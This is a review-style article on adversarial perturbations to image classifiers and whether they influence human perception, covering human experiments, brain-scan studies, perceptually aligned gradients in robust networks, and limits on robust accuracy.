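Veerabadran and colleagues think self-attention networks represent images more like people do. When shape and texture conflicted, their self-attention model classified images by shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional model. The self-attention model's perturbations also contained more edges, often along edges already in the photograph. People's preferences correlated weakly with the difference in edges (0.16).

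This large preference is harder to interpret than the small bias in Experiment 4. Both pictures in a pair were altered toward the same class, so the experiment had no second question for which the choice should reverse. People might prefer the self-attention version whatever the target class, simply because firmer edges make a picture look more like any object. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets, but that doesn't rule out a preference for firmer edges.

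### How large is a bias of two percentage points?

A choice rate of 52% can be reliable if enough people take part. Each person in Experiment 4 answered 96 questions, not counting the eight obvious ones. If these were split equally among the four bounds, the 389 people made about 9,300 choices at 2/255. In that many coin tosses, the share of heads would fall within about half a percentage point of 50% roughly two times in three, so 52% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

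It is still a tiny influence. Suppose that on each trial the perturbation either determines the answer or has no effect, in which case the viewer guesses. If it determines a share s of the answers, the choice rate is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

People's rate of 52% gives s = 4%, and the network's 85.3% gives about 71%. Inattention can explain only a little of the gap. Even if people had ignored the pictures on half of all trials, their rate on the other half would have been only 54%. Half seems a lot, given that obvious questions were used to exclude careless participants.

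*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. It cites other evidence that people can use visual signals too weak to give them any confidence or awareness. The limits of the eye can't be the whole explanation for these perturbations, because some of the information evidently got through.

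Perturbations also have almost no influence when people can answer by identifying the original object. In a direct classification test by Veerabadran and colleagues, people made relatively few errors even at 16/255. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much the same with perturbations from a standard ResNet-50. Their participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations disrupted people's answers only very weakly and did not draw them towards the intended class, at ℓ2 bounds of up to 30, which is about 20 of 255 steps in every colour value if spread evenly. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks had a far stronger effect.

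These results make sense if people respond to some of the same patterns as networks but give them much less weight. In a single photograph, the evidence for a vase outweighs the faint evidence for a cat. When people compare two versions of the photograph, the evidence for a vase is the same in both, so the faint evidence for a cat can affect their choice. A standard classifier weights the faint evidence heavily enough to choose the cat label even for a single photograph.

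This counts against a strict version of claim C, that people are completely insensitive to the information in perturbations. It is consistent with a weaker version, that people and classifiers weigh the same information very differently. It also gives some support to the stronger reading of claim A, because a perturbation towards "cat" evidently contains something that makes people slightly more likely to choose "cat".

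But these perturbations were unusual because each had to fool several networks at once. In Experiments 2 to 4, each also had to work after rotation, shrinking and shifting. These requirements favour patterns that many networks share, much as averaging does in the work of Menn and colleagues. A perturbation computed for one network may consist mostly of patterns that influence neither people nor other networks. Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed that their pictures looked less like the target class when they used fewer networks. They also suspected that the blurring layer was important, but Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong gain from it.

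Even for these shared patterns, the networks' biases poorly predicted which pictures would sway people. Across pictures, the correlation between people's bias and a separate network's bias was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4. Random variation in people's answers must have lowered these figures, so the true agreement is probably higher.

The seven people who wrote the 2018 study also worked on the 2023 one, so the two are less independent than they look. It would be especially useful for other researchers to repeat Experiment 4 at 2/255, since small differences in how pictures or participants are chosen could matter for an effect of this size.

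### Why do people give the perturbation so little weight?

Veerabadran and colleagues list several differences that might explain the gap. People learn from a much richer visual world than a collection of labelled photographs. They use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, they perceive depth and separate objects from their backgrounds, and their visual system has many feedback connections. Each idea has some support, because networks became more robust when researchers changed them in a similar way, for example by training them on several tasks at once.

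None of the experiments on people tested these explanations. Even when people could look at the pairs for as long as they wanted, the perturbations influenced them a little. Feedback may help people recognize the original object, but this result suggests that it doesn't entirely remove the perturbation's influence.

### What brain scans add

In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples* (2019), Han, Yoon and colleagues scanned 14 people while they looked at 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds each. The pictures were unaltered, perturbed so that the network VGG19 classified them as "gibbon", or covered with random noise. Participants had to press a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Their accuracy was 97.5% with unaltered pictures and 97.7% with pictures perturbed by projected gradient descent, and no kind of noise made a significant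 difference.

This test could easily have missed an influence of the noise on people. Half the pictures showed human or animal faces, so somebody who saw a gibbon in one of them would still have given the right answer. Accuracy was also close to 100%, which left little room for a small bias to appear.

Han and colleagues measured how similar the brain's responses to different pictures were to one another, and checked whether the network grouped the pictures in the same way. Brain responses to adversarial pictures significantly resembled the network's responses to the clean ones, but brain responses to randomly noisy pictures did not. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas register the adversarial noise and later areas correct for it. However, brain responses to the *clean* pictures did not significantly resemble the network's responses either, which is strange if the method works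 well. The researchers also matched the strength of the random noise to the adversarial noise by eye, so the difference may not be specific to adversarial patterns.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, scanned only three people, one of them an author, but showed them both slightly perturbed photographs and noise that AlexNet confidently classified as objects. In early visual areas, the similarities between brain responses largely followed what people saw. AlexNet's intermediate layers showed no such match with its answers. A model trained to predict brain responses to ordinary photographs also worked for the perturbed ones, but not for the noise. The researchers perturbed the photographs with a weak attack that kept adding random noise whenever it helped fool the network, because a stronger method had produced changes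 that people could hardly see.

More recent work has not settled how the brain responds to faint perturbations. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* assumes that perturbations of 2/255 hardly change brain activity, but its brain recordings come only from people looking at unaltered pictures. In September 2025, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* still said it was unknown how targeted noise affects the responses of small volumes of brain tissue.

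## What do perturbations look like when a classifier is trained to resist them?

Perturbations from a standard classifier barely influence people, but those computed for an adversarially trained one can change what people say they see. The difference is visible in the gradient of the loss, which attackers follow to compute perturbations. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed this gradient as a picture, only rescaling and clipping its values. It looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other parts of the object that people can recognise.

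### Why the gradient changes

Tsipras and colleagues explain the change with a made-up problem much like the earlier example of brightness and a faint pattern. Every image has one strong coordinate and thousands of weak ones. The strong coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The average of the weak coordinates predicts the label almost perfectly, but a small change to each of them reverses that prediction.

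After standard training, a common type of linear classifier is provably right more than 99% of the time on unaltered images and less than 1% of the time under attack. After adversarial training, it relies instead on a single strong coordinate and is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, as long as ε is below 1. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights, so standard training gives a gradient spread faintly over thousands of coordinates, while adversarial training gives one concentrated on the strong coordinate. An attacker then has to change that coordinate to change the answer, and such a change is much easier to see.

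In this problem, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered images is right at most 19% of the time under the attack.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a geometric explanation. Suppose training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the length of the gradient,

λ‖∇f(x)‖² = λ‖on-manifold part‖² + λ‖off-manifold part‖².

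Reducing on-manifold sensitivity raises the loss, because the classifier needs some of it to tell the classes apart, but reducing off-manifold sensitivity doesn't affect the loss on ordinary images. The earlier example classifier computes au + b(v₁ + … + v_k), with a = 1, b = 0.1 and k = 10,000. The squared length of its gradient is 101, of which the off-manifold directions contribute 100. Setting b to zero therefore removes 99% of the penalty without changing the answer on any natural image.

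Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved much like this. With little or no penalty, random steps off the estimated manifold changed the output more than random steps along it. As the penalty grew, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. With a very strong penalty, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. At intermediate robustness, the gradients most resembled a diffusion model's score, which points towards more probable images. Adversarial training and training with random noise gave the same pattern.

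This fits the geometric version of claim B. But Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, which may discard faint patterns that natural images contain, and they judged resemblance with LPIPS instead of asking people. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy, which it shouldn't do if it removed only sensitivity to changes that never occur among natural images. Some of the sensitivity it removes was probably helping the classifier, as claim A and the made-up problem would lead us to expect.

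Recognisable gradients also appear without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image.

### Making pictures with a classifier

When Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust networks with a much larger ε than they had used in training, the perturbed images often looked like pictures of another class. The same attack on a standard network produced a noisy version of the original image.

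Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to generate images. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to one class, then changed it step by step to raise the network's score for that class. This is a targeted attack with a large perturbation bound, and it produced recognisable animals and objects. With small changes to the objective, the same method filled in missing parts of photographs and turned horses into zebras. The ImageNet network used to generate the pictures classified only 45% of ordinary photographs correctly, so a classifier can produce recognisable features without being especially accurate.

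The starting images help make the results recognisable, because they already have the typical colours and layout of the class. When Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise, even the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures for only a few classes.

On the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, the generated ImageNet pictures did better than those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator (259 against 233). They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues point out that the Inception Score is higher for pictures that another classifier labels confidently, and that their pictures are in effect adversarial images, which transfer between classifiers. In one test, they found that a robust classifier for horses and zebras had learned too little about the animals themselves to translate pictures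 of one into the other.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* argued that robust networks should be closer to human vision because they ignore small changes that people also ignore. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that claims like this rested mostly on visualisations and still needed proper tests with people.

### Do recognisable gradients make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual order. They trained networks to have recognisable gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and then measured robustness. Their loss was

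L(x, y) + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), g(x, t))],

where fₜ is the network's score for class t and g(x, t) is the direction in which that score's gradient ought to point. The second term is small when the two directions agree.

They tried several choices of g. The simplest pointed from x towards one arbitrary training image of class t, or towards the average of all training images in that class. The most elaborate used a diffusion model and subtracted the gradient of log p(x) from the gradient of log p(x|t), which leaves the direction that makes class t more probable. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

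| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

All the gradient-trained networks were far more robust than the standard one. Those trained with the diffusion model's gradients came fairly close to adversarially trained networks in robustness to ℓ2 attacks. They were more robust than adversarially trained networks at ℓ2 = 1 (twice the bound in the table) and on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. Increasing λ made the gradients more recognisable and the networks more robust.

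It is less clear that recognisability is the cause. Pointing every gradient towards a single arbitrary picture per class already gave 46.6%. Such a direction hardly captures what distinguishes a cat from a dog, but it varies very little between neighbouring images, so the training may work by making the network smoother. With class averages, the direction from one class to another is roughly the difference between their average images. Tanay and Griffin's nearest-centroid classifier uses the same difference, and boundaries of that kind are hard to cross with a small step. A good control would train gradients towards a fixed but meaningless coarse pattern for each class, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

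### Perturbations that change people's answers

In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues ran the missing test of whether such perturbations affect people. They used perturbations from a standard ResNet-50, which hardly affected people, and from three versions adversarially trained at ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. For all four models, the 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no mask before or after it, and chose among nine kinds of animal. Some perturbations were untargeted, and others were aimed at one of the eight wrong classes. The researchers corrected the results for careless answers, whose rate they estimated from trials with a simple circle or triangle.

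With the network trained at a bound of 3, untargeted perturbations of length 30 led people to choose a different class from the original about 90% of the time. Targeted perturbations led them to choose the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Moving the picture the same distance towards a real photograph of the target class left people's choices at the baseline. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

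A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and people can still name the object when random noise of that length covers the picture. But it is larger than most attacks use, and it can be plainly visible. Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by about 20 of 255 steps, two and a half times the usual 8. An ℓ2 bound also lets the attacker concentrate the change. A length of 30 is enough to alter every colour value in a 34×34-pixel patch by half the full range, which could give a dog a different nose.

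The strength of adversarial training also mattered. Perturbations from the network trained at a bound of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3. Training at 10 did not increase the effect further, and that network's untargeted perturbations had less effect relative to their length. Srinivas and colleagues likewise found the most recognisable gradients at an intermediate level of robustness. People were also less sensitive than the networks, typically needing a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as much as a second network with the same robust training.

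The starting picture mattered surprisingly little. Targeted perturbations succeeded 55% of the time on arbitrary internet photographs and 70% of the time on pure noise, although some of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing.

For adversarially trained networks, this strongly supports the bolder reading of claim A, that a perturbation supplies evidence for the wrong class. People can see that evidence even when it hasn't been averaged or enlarged. The same experiment supports claim A much less for standard networks, whose perturbations had the same length and targets but did not change people's answers. How recognisable a perturbation is therefore depends on the classifier it was computed for.

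That also limits claim C. People and standard classifiers weigh the information in an image very differently, but this is partly because of how engineers train the classifiers, and adversarial training reduces the difference. The limits of the eye can't explain the contrast between standard and adversarially trained networks, because the perturbations had the same ℓ2 budget and people viewed them under the same conditions.

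Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby pictures "wormholes" between categories, a term that suggests human vision has flaws like those of networks. But if a perturbation paints a cat's face over a dog's, "cat" may be a reasonable answer rather than a perceptual error. Participants had to choose one animal and couldn't report seeing parts of two, so the results don't show whether they misperceived the picture or recognized a real change in it.

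### Steering neurons with faint changes

The same laboratory has since tested whether much fainter changes reach the later stages of the visual system. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the last stage of the pathway that supports object recognition. On the first day they measured the responses of about ten recording sites to natural images. Overnight they fitted a network model to those responses and computed perturbations meant to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. The next day they showed the monkeys new images with and without the perturbations.

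In six experiments with three monkeys, the perturbations produced strong, selective changes. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the unaltered images and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. When the researchers combined several sites into a single goal, the typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations of normal activity, and the unintended changes were much smaller. The network overestimated the size of the effects but predicted fairly well which goals would be easiest to reach.

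The researchers could barely see the changes in the pictures. So information in a faint perturbation can reach parts of the visual system well beyond the eye, as experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues had also suggested. However, the monkeys did not have to identify anything, and a large change in a few selected neurons does not necessarily alter what an animal recognises.

### When the original label no longer fits

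If perturbations made to fool robust networks can change what people see, the usual measure of robustness has a problem, because it always counts the original label as correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, encountered this problem at the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so 2,629 attacked test images fooled it.

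Three people and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to name those images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Many of the others showed no clear object.

The researchers estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly name every attacked image the network got right. This implies that people correctly named about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

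The study was small, and all three people belonged to the research team. Their accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so they must have got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some were hard to name before anyone attacked them. The attack targeted the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them.

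Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data and fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. They adjusted B and E for the quality of the generated images. Even with perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

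The researchers take the close agreement between the two estimates of 90% as a sign that invalid images explain the ceiling, but it could be partly luck. People saw images that fooled one network, while the formula extrapolates to much more robust networks, whose perturbations might be more recognisable and so invalidate more labels. The calculation also assumes 2024 training methods. Still, a perfect score is probably the wrong goal at this bound. The researchers found early signs that attacks during training create invalid images too. If so, adversarial training teaches a network to keep a label that people would drop.

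Progress has been slow since then. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (June 2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues added random noise to each image and smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter before an adversarially trained network classified it. They reported 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a stronger version that accounts for the randomness. They said one entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench scored higher under AutoAttack. They suspect that the filter hides useful gradients from some attacks, in which case part of the gain on larger perturbations is not real. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 CIFAR-10 networks listed on RobustBench for this bound all date from 2018 to 2024.

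### Robust networks still draw different categories

Recognisable perturbations might suggest that robust networks classify pictures much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The most robust, a transformer called Swin-L, scored 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The researchers searched BigGAN's possible outputs for pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, such as one that the first network called a lion and the second a golden retriever. They made 1,008 of these pictures, and ten people chose between the two labels for each one, without a time limit.

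The four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make two networks disagree. The average had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two networks had chosen it too, but the individual figures show that none of the four consistently agreed with people. In a simulation where one network's boundaries matched those of people, that network's agreement was over 85%. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

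A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks had clearly learned something that people also use. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within the norm bound around natural images, and the pictures in their study could lie well outside that bound. Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more closely with people.
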